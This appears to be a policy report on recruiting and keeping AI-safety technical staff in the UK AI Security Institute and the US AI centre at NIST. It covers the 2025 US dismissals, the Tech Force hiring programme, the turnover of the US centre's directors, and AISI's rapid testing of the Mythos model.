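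He also had more freedom to change what he worked on than most companies would give a senior scientist. At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases. By the end, he was spending about 20% of his time on alignment and the rest across most of the institute's research teams.

Strong colleagues may be the hardest attraction for AISI to preserve. Hogarth used Irving's name to recruit other researchers, and losing somebody like him can make AISI less attractive to others. Irving recommended AISI to people early in their careers partly because "world-class research leaders" would mentor them. Each senior departure weakens that offer a little, at least until AISI finds a successor of similar standing.

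Access to models is also less secure than AISI's adverts imply. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House reportedly asked companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. Because access is voluntary, British ministers could not simply order the companies to continue. A 17-day interruption is unlikely to make anybody resign, but a long one might, because testers would lose much of their reason for accepting government pay.

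Even with normal access, some research is easier inside a company. Irving's examples were experiments that need very large training runs or a complete view of the newest models' inner workings. A researcher drawn to such questions may have to leave AISI to pursue them.

Limits on publishing could also push people out, though there is little public evidence that AISI has lost staff over them. Researchers build their reputations largely on published work, and AISI's staff handle companies' secrets and sensitive findings about weapons and hacking, so a tester could spend most of a two-year term on work that a future employer will never see. AISI does still publish a good deal, including its findings on Mythos and the testing software Inspect, and Irving did not list publishing limits among his reasons for leaving.

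Pay probably matters more to researchers when their contracts come up for renewal than when they joined. New recruits know they are taking a pay cut. Two years later, they have seen former colleagues' shares rise, they may have children or a mortgage, and AISI's top salary is still the £145,000 it was when they joined. Their experience testing several companies' models has also made them more valuable to employers, so they give up more pay by staying, even if the mission matters to them as much as ever.

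Bureaucracy seems to be a smaller problem than it was. Irving wrote that friction with the rest of government had "in many ways reduced over time", because officials who saw good results gave AISI more freedom. He was a senior figure with easy access to decision-makers, so a junior engineer may have noticed less improvement. Much of AISI's freedom depended on trust built up with DSIT. The government has decided to move AISI to the Cabinet Office, so AISI's managers will have to deal with a different personnel department just as the first large group of fixed terms comes up for renewal.

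## What the changes of government did to staff

Most of the people known to have left AISI chose to go. In the United States, the Trump administration dismissed thousands of recently hired federal employees within weeks of taking office in January 2025, and some technologists resigned in protest. Most of the AI talent surge's recruits were gone by April. The specialists who tested frontier models seem to have kept their jobs in the main round of dismissals at NIST, although press reports had predicted they would lose them.

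### The first weeks of 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis of the talent surge, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 measures he cancelled in *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025). In the introduction to the new order, he criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but did not mention AI.

The revocation ended the White House's push for AI hiring but did not dismiss anyone. Fortune (2025) pointed out that it also left the US AI Safety Institute in place.

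Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, left on 5 February 2025, almost exactly a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Rob Reich had left on 17 January, so within three weeks the institute lost two of the seven leaders the government had announced in early 2024. The institute's staff also missed the international AI summit in Paris that February.

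### NIST: 497 jobs threatened, 73 lost

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15% of its staff. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half the staff of a programme that subsidises American semiconductor factories and research under the CHIPS Act of 2022. Axios wrote that the cuts would leave the US AI Safety Institute "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported the same day that some employees had received verbal warnings, but officials were still deciding how many people to dismiss.

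The Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST on 3 March, about one in seven of the number threatened with dismissal. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked on the semiconductor programme and that none of the 73 were technical staff. The institute may have lost some administrators in this round, but probably no testers.

It is unclear why the number fell so far. NIST may have persuaded the department that it needed the others, or officials may have become more cautious after a court ruled against similar dismissals a few days earlier.

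Some commentary from the weeks between the threat and the dismissals therefore overstates the loss. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) treated the 497 as roughly 500 AI experts and compared them with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. But many of the 497 worked on semiconductors, and more than 400 of the 497 were not dismissed on 3 March.

### The Digital Service and 18F

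Trump renamed the US Digital Service the United States DOGE Service on his first day in office (CBS News, *21 DOGE staffers, whose employment predated Musk agency, resign*). DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk.

The next day, visitors began to interview the existing staff. Some of the visitors would not give their names, and some asked about political loyalty, according to a resignation letter quoted in *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse* (Slodysko and Tau, 2025). In February the office laid off about 40 people. On 25 February, 21 of the remaining 65 or so resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to "compromise core government systems".

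On these figures, the office lost 61 of about 105 people in just over five weeks. The Digital Service previously had more than 200 staff, so either many others had already left or the figures cover only part of the office.

Musk's team tried to keep engineers. Most of the 40 people dismissed were designers, product managers, and personnel or contracting staff. The only engineer among them, Jonathan Kamens, believed he was dismissed for publicly supporting Kamala Harris and criticizing Musk. The resignations then took away some of the technical staff the team had kept. The 21 people who resigned included engineers and data scientists, and all of them had held senior roles at technology companies.

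The General Services Administration (GSA) closed 18F, its technology consultancy for other agencies, on 1 March. The closure affected about 90 people, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran the division that housed 18F, told the staff at about one in the morning that the office was "non-critical". According to FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch*, Shedd cited two of Trump's February orders and guidance to cut "non-essential consulting". Musk had announced weeks earlier that 18F was "deleted" when he reposted a description of it as a "far left government computer office".

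18F built websites and public services, including a free tax-filing system. Its closure mattered to AI recruitment because the unit, though not a frontier AI one, employed the kind of engineers the surge had been trying to attract.

### What the courts reversed

The NIST dismissals were part of a much larger purge of probationary employees. In late February, a federal judge in California found that OPM had no power to order other agencies to dismiss their staff, according to Gilbert Employment Law (2025), a firm that represents dismissed federal workers. OPM had emailed agencies on 14 February to start the dismissals, with template letters citing poor performance, but nothing indicated that anybody had reviewed the employees' work.

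OPM then revised its guidance to say that it had not directed the dismissals and that agencies had "ultimate decision-making authority". The ruling concerned particular agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Park Service. Commerce went ahead with dismissals at NIST anyway, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). Other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, began to take dismissed staff back.

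Courts also ordered agencies to reinstate dismissed workers, but the Supreme Court set aside one order covering six agencies on 8 April, and an appeals court blocked another the next day. Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025) reported that both courts found the groups and states bringing the cases had no right to sue, without deciding whether the dismissals were lawful.

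In September 2025 the same appeals court told the lower court to dismiss the states' case, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Lose Bid to Stop Trump Firing Probationary Workers* (2025). The legal question was still open in July 2026, when dismissed employees of the Homeland Security and Interior departments took it to another appeals court. Their lawyers argue in Gupta Wessler's *Brief of Petitioners* (2026) that the government was really reducing staff numbers, which it may do only under rules that favour veterans and long-serving staff.

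| Group | Threatened | Carried out | Reversed or still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probationary employees across government | No single figure | More than 24,000 dismissals | Courts ordered reinstatements; higher courts lifted the orders in April 2025 |
| NIST | 497 dismissals | 73 dismissals | No public count of people who returned |
| US Digital Service | No figure | About 40 layoffs, then 21 resignations | No known reversal |
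| 18F | Musk's "deleted" post | Closure, with about 90 jobs lost | Appeal still pending in March 2026 |

In May 2025, about 80 former 18F employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' complaints. They said GSA had targeted them for their perceived political beliefs, according to Newsday. Trump had recently dismissed the board's chair. *A one-year update from 18F* (2026), by 18F alumni, reports that the case was still unresolved ten months after the appeal and that many of the former staff had found other jobs.

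An AI engineer with other offers is unlikely to wait that long. Even a win in court would probably bring compensation instead of putting the team back together.

### Why the newest staff went first

An American agency that wants to shrink has three main ways to remove staff, and all of them tend to fall on recent recruits.

The easiest way to cut staff is to dismiss people on probation, which usually lasts one year in the competitive service and up to two in the excepted service. Probation is meant to let managers remove people who turn out to be bad at the job, so an agency has to give less justification than it would for dismissing an established employee. People on probation also have few rights of appeal.

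An agency can also end a fixed-term appointment or let it run out. The third way to remove staff is a formal reduction in force, in which the agency abolishes posts and ranks the people who hold them. The ranking favours veterans and people with long service, so a recent recruit again tends to lose their job. Closing a whole office, as GSA did with 18F, leaves even long-serving staff with little protection.

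The government had recruited most of its AI specialists since late 2023, so they were among its newest employees. If all 250 of the surge's recruits had one year of probation, those who had joined since mid-February 2024 would still have been on probation in mid-February 2025, and so easy to dismiss. At the surge's early rate of about 34 hires a month, roughly 50 people joined between mid-February and the end of March 2024. About 78 more joined by the end of October, for a total of about 130, or just over half of the recruits. If they all had two years of probation, all 250 would have been easy to dismiss.

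The surge relied on temporary posts and short fellowships, which made hiring fast but also made the recruits easy to remove. Agencies could fill temporary posts before they had permanent funding or a settled job description, and short fellowships appealed to people who did not want a career in government. The recruits' lack of job security was a weakness whether or not anyone designing these posts in 2023 expected a purge.

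A manager can protect a recruit by showing that the work is essential. The February dismissals were supposed to start with probationary employees whose posts were not "mission critical", which may be why NIST kept its technical staff. But this works only if senior officials understand the work and are willing to argue for it, and the US AI Safety Institute had just lost its director.

Until April 2025, a federal employee who reached the end of probation without hearing anything normally became permanent. Under a rule Trump introduced that month, employees instead lose their jobs unless their agency certifies them, which is why CAISI's later job notice includes a certification requirement. According to OPM (2025), if an agency fails to certify someone because of an administrative error, its head has 30 days to ask OPM to reinstate them.

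### How many of the surge's recruits left

Angelica Quirarte, who helped run the surge's recruitment, told TIME that she had helped hire about 250 AI experts and that about 10% were still in government in April 2025, which would mean about 225 had left. Bennett, who reported her estimate, put the number hired at more than 200. At the same percentage, that would mean about 180 or more had left.

Quirarte knew the recruits well, but she had resigned 23 days into the new administration and presumably relied on what former colleagues told her. Those who had lost their jobs may have been more likely to contact her than those who kept them. Several other former officials told Bennett that the administration had pushed out most of the recruits, which supports a figure above half but not necessarily 90%.

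The known cuts account for only some of the losses. The task force planned for the Digital Service and GSA's two fellowship programmes to take in about 94 of the recruits by the summer of 2024, and Homeland Security's AI Corps took in more than 30. Even if all of them left, that would be about 124 people. Agencies hired the rest individually, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many they kept.

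Some staff would have left even without a change of government. The 21 Presidential Innovation Fellows who joined by the end of March 2024 were on one-year placements, so many were due to finish by the spring of 2025.

An estimated 150 to 225 of about 250 recruits had left by late April 2025, including people who resigned or whose terms ended. The government must have dismissed fewer than that, perhaps far fewer. Few of those who left can have been frontier researchers, since the surge had probably hired only about ten.

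The dismissals may have done more lasting damage to recruitment. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the White House's national AI office under Biden, told Bennett that many people would now "think twice" about working for the government. Mulligan and Quirarte both served in the previous administration and had reason to defend its work. But their prediction is plausible, because the government pays less than AI companies and has traditionally offered more job security in return, which by March 2025 it could no longer easily promise new recruits.

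### The administration's reasons

The general reason given for the cuts was that the government employed too many people. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, responded to the Digital Service resignations by saying that Trump would make the government "more efficient and more accountable".

The administration wanted less attention to AI's risks and more to growth. Vice President JD Vance promised at the Paris summit that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide". Frazier answered the argument that removing cautious staff would speed up progress by saying that NIST mostly carries out policies that other officials set. An administration that wants faster progress can therefore give the same engineers different instructions.

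In a memo on using AI in government on 3 April, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies to recruit AI staff and to look for people with experience of "designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems". Some agencies had dismissed people with this experience a few weeks earlier.

The two policies are compatible in principle, since a government can want fewer employees overall but more AI engineers. It may also reasonably prefer engineers who have run large systems to the lawyers and policy staff who were also counted in the surge. That would explain why the administration spared most engineers at the Digital Service and technical staff at NIST. But an administration following such a plan would have checked which probationary employees had the skills it wanted before dismissing them. OPM sent agencies template letters about poor performance, which suggests that it cared more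 about speed.

### What the two new names meant

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. According to MeriTalk, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. But the institute had no power to regulate.

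The centre's duties changed less than the language Lutnick used to describe them. It kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for dangerous abilities. The main additions, as SSTI listed them, concerned foreign competition. CAISI was to assess rival countries' AI systems, look for hidden "backdoors" in them, and resist foreign regulation that it considered a burden on American companies. MacKenzie welcomed this as the institute's "core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for the institute and had a strong reason to present the change as continuity, but the list of duties largely supports him.

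People who wanted to test models for dangerous abilities could still do that at CAISI, but the new name might make those who had joined to slow down reckless development feel less welcome.

Britain had made a similar change on 14 February, the day of OPM's email about dismissals, when it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is mostly true of the institute's testing of models, but in 2023 and 2024 it had also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms, and Chris Summerfield, to study AI's effects on society, so its early interests were broader than the new name suggests.

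Kyle also gave AISI a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. In his letter to the Commons science committee, he warned that some risks might come "from the models themselves". AISI could therefore keep working on the risk that AI systems escape human control, one of the main concerns of the safety researchers it had hired. The change of name was partly presentational and probably made the institute easier to defend to politicians who disliked the word "safety".

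### Two changes of prime minister in Britain

AISI has been through two changes of leadership without mass dismissals. In July 2024, Labour defeated the Conservative government that had created it. Keir Starmer's government kept the institute's leaders and its pay scale, and the technical team continued to grow.

Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister by July 2026. Within weeks, his government announced that AISI would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). Burnham also gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet meetings.

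AISI lost several senior people around this time, but nothing public suggests that Burnham removed them for political reasons. The Cabinet Office quoted Burnham praising Jade Leung when she gave up her full-time jobs, and his government kept her as an adviser. The new director, Henry de Zoete, had worked for Sunak.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (October 2026), Narayan called AISI "a brilliant part of the British state" and compared its staff with the wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). On the same day, AISI published a letter to him from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. Directors of research institutes do not usually write to a prime minister in public, and these two presumably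 expected him to be sympathetic.

### Why AISI kept its staff

The American experience suggests that cross-party support, though an obvious explanation, does not protect individual employees. In Britain, the Conservatives founded the institute, Labour planned to strengthen it, and neither party made it an election issue. In the United States, Frazier noted, bipartisan groups in both the Senate and the House had called for the government to recruit more AI experts. Support in Congress may have helped the US AI Safety Institute survive as an organisation under a new name, but it didn't stop the dismissals elsewhere in government, because the president could make them without a vote in Congress.

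British employment law gave AISI's recruits little protection. In 2024, employees generally could not claim unfair dismissal until they had worked for their employer for two years, and the original taskforce was only 15 months old when Labour took office. Many of the technical staff may also have been on fixed-term contracts. If the new government had wanted to remove them, it could probably have done so with a few months' notice.

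Custom mattered more than law in determining how a change of government affected staff. British ministers ordinarily leave decisions about individual civil servants to permanent officials, and a new government brings in only its ministers and a small number of political advisers. An incoming American president fills about 4,000 posts, so officials expect much more disruption. Even there, though, custom had protected junior career staff until 2025, when the new administration took the exceptional step of dismissing tens of thousands of them in a few weeks.

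Ministers' interest in AI seems to best explain why AISI has prospered. Starmer made Leung his adviser, and Burnham put the institute in his own office. AISI's results, such as its tests of Mythos, also gave ministers a reason to value it. The institute would have been much easier to close in July 2024, when the prime minister who founded it had left office and it had only a little over 30 technical researchers.

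AISI was also lucky in the governments that followed the one that founded it. Only one of the two changes of prime minister since then brought in a different party, and Labour did not want to shrink the civil service quickly or drop work on AI risk. No government hostile to the institute has yet taken office, so nobody knows how well its staff would survive one. If such a government took office when many 24-month appointments were about to end, it could decline to renew them instead of dismissing anybody.

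## Rebuilding in the United States, 2025 to 2026

Nine months after closing 18F, the Trump administration began to recruit technologists again. On 15 December 2025 it launched US Tech Force, which planned to place about 1,000 engineers in federal agencies. Four days later, the US centre at NIST appealed for AI experts. By November 2026, Tech Force had about 500 people working, while the US centre had no permanent director and none of its teams was hiring.

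### The Tech Force offer

In December 2025, OPM director Scott Kupor told agencies that the government had "critical skills gaps" in AI, cybersecurity and data science, as Bogardus reported in *Trump team plans ‘US Tech Force’* (2025). He proposed to fill them mainly with early-career software engineers and data scientists. They would serve for two years on $150,000 to $200,000 a year, and the first might start in March 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

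OPM finds and tests the candidates, but each agency chooses its own recruits, employs them and pays them from its existing budget. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that agencies make the appointments under Schedule A, so they don't have to rate and rank applicants as usual. OPM planned to recruit about 1,000 people a year and have the first full group in place by September 2026.

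Tech Force pays very well for people at this stage of their careers. Its recruits enter at grade 14 of the General Schedule, whereas the US Digital Corps, the older programme for young technologists, started its Washington fellows at grade 9 on $86,000. A person familiar with Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that its applicants lacked the experience usual at grade 14. In February 2026, CAISI advertised a job testing frontier models that required at least a year of specialised experience, and the minimum salary was about $28,000 less than the lowest at Tech Force.

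OPM named 29 companies as the first partners, including OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta and xAI, but not Anthropic. By May 2026 there were about 40. The companies offer training and mentors, and can nominate experienced managers to lead teams of young recruits. When the two years end, they will meet the recruits at a job fair. OPM presents the fair as one of the attractions of the job in *Making Government Cool Again*.

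Kupor expects many recruits to leave for companies, but he has also said he wants technical talent to stay in government "long term". LawAI suggested that the president could let people who complete the programme take permanent federal jobs without competing for them, as former Peace Corps volunteers can. That would cost little and remove an obstacle for anyone who wanted to stay.

### Company shares during government service

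The managers take unpaid leave from their companies and become full-time federal employees. When Kupor said they would not have to sell their shares, Rob Shriver, a former acting director of OPM, asked what rules would guard against conflicts of interest.

The harder legal problem was unvested shares, which managers had been promised but did not yet own. Section 209 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for anybody except the government to pay a federal employee for government work. If shares that vested during a manager's leave counted as pay for government work, both the manager and the company could be prosecuted. OPM called this an "existential challenge", because almost anyone it wanted from a technology company would have unvested shares.

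*Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes a hypothetical engineer at a large listed company who was awarded shares in December 2024. The shares vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, and the engineer takes a year's leave to join the government in January 2026. If the award were worth $300,000, the engineer would receive four instalments of $25,000 during that year, on top of a federal salary.

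The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this arrangement does not in itself break the law. The company awarded the shares for earlier work, before anyone had discussed a government job, and would have kept to the same vesting schedule if the engineer had taken leave for another reason. Speeding up the schedule to help somebody enter government can still be illegal.

The opinion depends on recruits staying out of any matter affecting their company, and on OPM's description of the jobs as "discrete technology projects" that do not involve making policy. These conditions suit an engineer replacing an old housing database much better than one testing frontier models. An engineer on leave from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models and might have to avoid its closest competitors' models too. The opinion also does not address start-ups, whose share schemes are less standardised, so it gives only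 limited reassurance to researchers at young AI companies.

Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing staff it already had with people who might be "beholden to an outside employer", according to beSpacific's *DOJ clears way for government to hire technologists*. Recusal covers decisions about the employer itself, but a manager who expects to return to a cloud-computing company might still favour the kind of system it sells. So far, this concern applies to few people. In May 2026, three or four managers were about to start and about 15 were in the pipeline.

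### From candidates to staff

Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported in late May that agencies had hired 180 to 200 people but only ten had started work. The first had joined OPM about three weeks earlier, a year after finishing college. Kupor said he was "learning the government hiring process does take time".

| Date in 2026 | Progress | People at work |
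|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Over 700 candidates available to agencies | 0 |
| Late May | 180 to 200 hired | About 10 |
| June | 911 candidates on OPM's lists | About 60 |
| 17 November | Hiring continues | About 500 |

The November figure comes from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 88 people started each month between June and mid-November. At that rate, Tech Force would reach 1,000 in about May 2027, more than a year after the earliest date Kupor had suggested. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that the programme would meet its goal but did not give a date.

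Most of the delay came after OPM had found the candidates. Agencies' personnel offices were not used to choosing from a central list, and some wrongly thought they had to give priority to laid-off federal employees. The Department of Housing and Urban Development was only starting background checks in late May, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The department's chief information officer, Eric Sidle, blamed competing demands on agencies' personnel staff and praised OPM.

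The special hiring authority did not remove every obstacle to Tech Force hiring. Pete Waterman, who runs a programme for approving cloud services at the General Services Administration, wrote in a public post in August that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on administrative leave over the post.

LawAI had warned about this stage. The Presidential Management Fellows programme also had OPM choose finalists for agencies to hire, and over its last ten years about half of the finalists never got a federal job. Tech Force has avoided failure on that scale, though perhaps only because its managers kept pressing agencies. In June, Kupor told agencies, in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026), to set targets for interviews and offers and to put a senior official in charge of hiring for each main occupation.

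### What the Tech Force recruits do

There is no public breakdown of the 500 by job or agency. The best guide is Kupor's June list of 911 candidates, made up of 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. All had passed an outside technical assessment and an interview, and all the posts were in the Washington area.

OPM planned to use some recruits to look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. Sidle wanted 50 to 100 people to modernise his department's systems. LawAI judged that Tech Force focused more on old government computer systems than on evaluating frontier models, and suggested adding evaluation to the list of projects, partly because the work might attract better applicants. The Commerce Department takes part in Tech Force, so it could send recruits to the US centre, but there is no public sign that it has.

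The 500 may include people in military jobs. Graham reported in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (2026) that the Defense Department's own recruitment drive operates under Tech Force. Officials have not published a civilian total.

Tech Force brought in about twice as many people in 11 months as Biden's AI talent surge did in its first year. The totals aren't directly comparable because the surge's figure was for AI practitioners, while Tech Force also takes general software engineers. Still, getting 500 people started is an achievement for a programme that had only ten in May.

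FedScoop, using OPM's data, counted more than 16,500 people lost from federal IT jobs since Trump took office, so Tech Force had replaced only about 3% of them. Donald Moynihan, who teaches public policy at Michigan, told Nextgov/FCW that the government needed technologists partly because DOGE had driven out talented ones. He also worried that the newcomers might not understand the legal limits on public servants.

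### Seventeen tasks and a call for experts

The US centre, then called CAISI, needed people for much more specialised work. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave it 17 tasks, by NIST's count. They cover security research, testing models for national security, analysis of foreign competitors, measurement science, voluntary standards and coordination with other agencies.

Slides presented by NIST (2026) quote several of the plan's instructions. CAISI was to keep national security tests up to date and examine leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. It was also to help write guidelines for agencies that test AI themselves and contribute to security standards for AI data centres. By March 2026 it was chairing an interagency group on national security testing that included the National Security Agency and the Energy Department. This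 range of work would have been hard to staff even for a much larger organisation, since a good tester of hacking tools may know nothing about proteins or data centres.

On 19 December 2025, CAISI put out a call for software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists, structural biologists and people experienced in measuring how AI performs in real use. Anyone interested could fill in a short form. CAISI described itself as "a startup within government" and offered flexible hours.

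Its office in downtown San Francisco was probably a better reason to join than the slogan. Most of the leading AI companies are in or near the city, so an engineer could join the government without moving house or asking a partner to change jobs. Testers could also easily meet the companies' staff. Geoffrey Irving left AISI to return to the Bay Area, which shows how much location can matter. But the federal pay ceiling is the same in San Francisco as in Washington, and NIST says staff must work in person.

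NIST has not published how many people it hired for the "member of technical staff" posts it advertised in February 2026. In its March slides, it asked an outside advisory committee how to recruit "talented AI researchers" faster, so the adverts had evidently not solved its recruitment problem.

By 30 September 2026, the careers page listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time". The page was unchanged on 19 November, and no later advert for technical staff seems to have appeared.

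NIST gave no reason. A lack of money is a more likely explanation than full teams, since the whole centre receives $10 million a year and ABC News reported in November that it had lost staff. Hiring 500 recruits at the lowest Tech Force salary would cost agencies $75 million. Managers may also have been waiting for a permanent director, or for a decision about who was in charge.

### The removal of Collin Burns

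In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the centre tests, so he understood the work far better than an ordinary political appointee would have. The department replaced him within days.

Accounts of what happened differ. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, wrote that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked there. But Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (The Daily Signal, 2026) that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when Commerce selected somebody else. The Daily Signal originally wrote that Burns would leave CAISI, then corrected the story.

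They therefore differ on whether Burns had really become director and whether the White House or Commerce made the decision. The first difference may be mostly one of wording, since a new federal employee can begin work before the paperwork is complete. ABC News later described the director as "hired and then fired within days".

No official has publicly confirmed that Anthropic was the reason. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. But the timing makes the reported reason plausible. Anthropic had refused the Defense Department unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

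The ethics rules were also a legitimate reason to hesitate. Burns might have needed permission to deal with Anthropic during his first year, which would have been awkward for the head of a testing centre. But before choosing him, Commerce knew, or could easily have found out, where he had worked.

Researchers leaving a frontier company for government already had to deal with their shares, recusal and a large pay cut. After April 2026, the case gave them another reason to be cautious, because their former employer might be in a dispute with the White House on the day they started.

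### Chris Fall's three months

Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He had long managed research but had not come from a frontier AI company. On 20 July 2026, three months after his appointment, the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning.

A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been meant to be temporary. That may be true, but in April the department had announced him as "the next Director" and praised the leadership he would bring. The statement Mitchell quoted had no mention of a short stay. Fall later became a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which announced the appointment in October (CSIS, 2026).

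Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of NIST's AI centre. He had been sworn in as head of NIST only three weeks earlier, so he had to learn both jobs at once. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November.

Like AISI's interim director, Raman could promise candidates little about the next two years, and the centre had no well-known scientist leading it to attract them.

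### Reporting to the White House

In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official told The Information that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, to help manage the centre.

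In November, ABC News described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still formally reported to Raman.

Responsibility for AI inside the White House had also been shifting. David Sacks had left as AI adviser earlier in the year, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross had clashed with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In October Trump gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). A senior official at the centre might therefore answer formally to Raman, informally to Kratsios and Cairncross, and indirectly to Clayton.

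Critics of the move fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies or the president. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told ABC News that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. A career tester can more easily report that a popular model is dangerous if a NIST scientist is the next to read the report.

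Supporters think the centre would gain prominence and perhaps money. The White House's explanation was that coordination with Commerce had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. This is believable, since NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months* reported that by July the administration had sidelined the centre in some of its biggest decisions on AI. Researchers who take a pay cut to influence policy will not stay long if nobody reads their results.

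Both readings could be right, because the president's advisers have more reason to control an office they listen to. Britain accepted a similar risk when it moved AISI into the prime minister's office. But the British government announced the transfer of a whole institute, with its directors and budget. The American arrangement covers a few officials and has no published terms, so staff who objected to pressure from above would not know which rules applied.

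By November there was little evidence for either prediction. The centre had stopped publishing its test reports, but it did so before the reported move, and in August members of Congress were already asking why. No extra money had been announced, although OpenAI had joined the calls for it.

### A centre without a law of its own

The Commerce Department set up the US centre in 2023, and Lutnick changed its name and duties by announcement in 2025. Because Congress never passed a law creating the centre, a future secretary could close it or merge it with another part of NIST in the same way.

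Its staff would not automatically lose their jobs, because they work for NIST, which Congress founded in 1901, and NIST could move them to other work. But a researcher who had given up a company salary to test frontier models would lose the work they had joined to do. The February 2026 posts can last up to four years, so somebody who started that spring might still be there in 2030, more than a year into the next president's term.

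A law could set the centre's duties, require it to publish results and specify whom its director reports to. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making the centre a permanent unit within NIST, according to MeriTalk. Depending on its wording, such a law could also make it harder for the White House to run the centre informally.

A law would do less for individual employees. NIST's founding law did not prevent the dismissal of 73 probationary staff in March 2025. A law also would not guarantee money, since Congress normally sets each agency's spending limit every year. Its main value to a recruit would be as a sign that the work was likely to outlast the current secretary.

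In 2024, committees in both houses of Congress approved bills to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law, but neither passed before that Congress ended in January 2025. No later bill to do so seems to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

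## Judging whether the hiring gave governments real capability

AISI's headcount shows that it can recruit. To find out whether the recruits gave the government an ability it lacked in 2023, it is more useful to ask four questions:

- Can AISI test a new frontier model quickly?
- Do companies change anything as a result?
- Do ministers use the findings?
- Can the work survive the loss of a key person?

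The same questions apply to the US centre, but they are harder to answer there because it has published so little about American models.

### Testing a new model quickly

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States with access to it. AISI released its findings six days later, according to The New York Times. It reported continued improvement on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. One of these simulations, a 32-step attack on a company network, would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

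The six days are counted from the announcement, and AISI may have had the model earlier. But it had also prepared by building two simulated networks and testing seven earlier models on them by late March. A government that started hiring testers on the day of the announcement would have had no networks to use and no earlier results for comparison. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that AISI's recruitment gave the government some capability.

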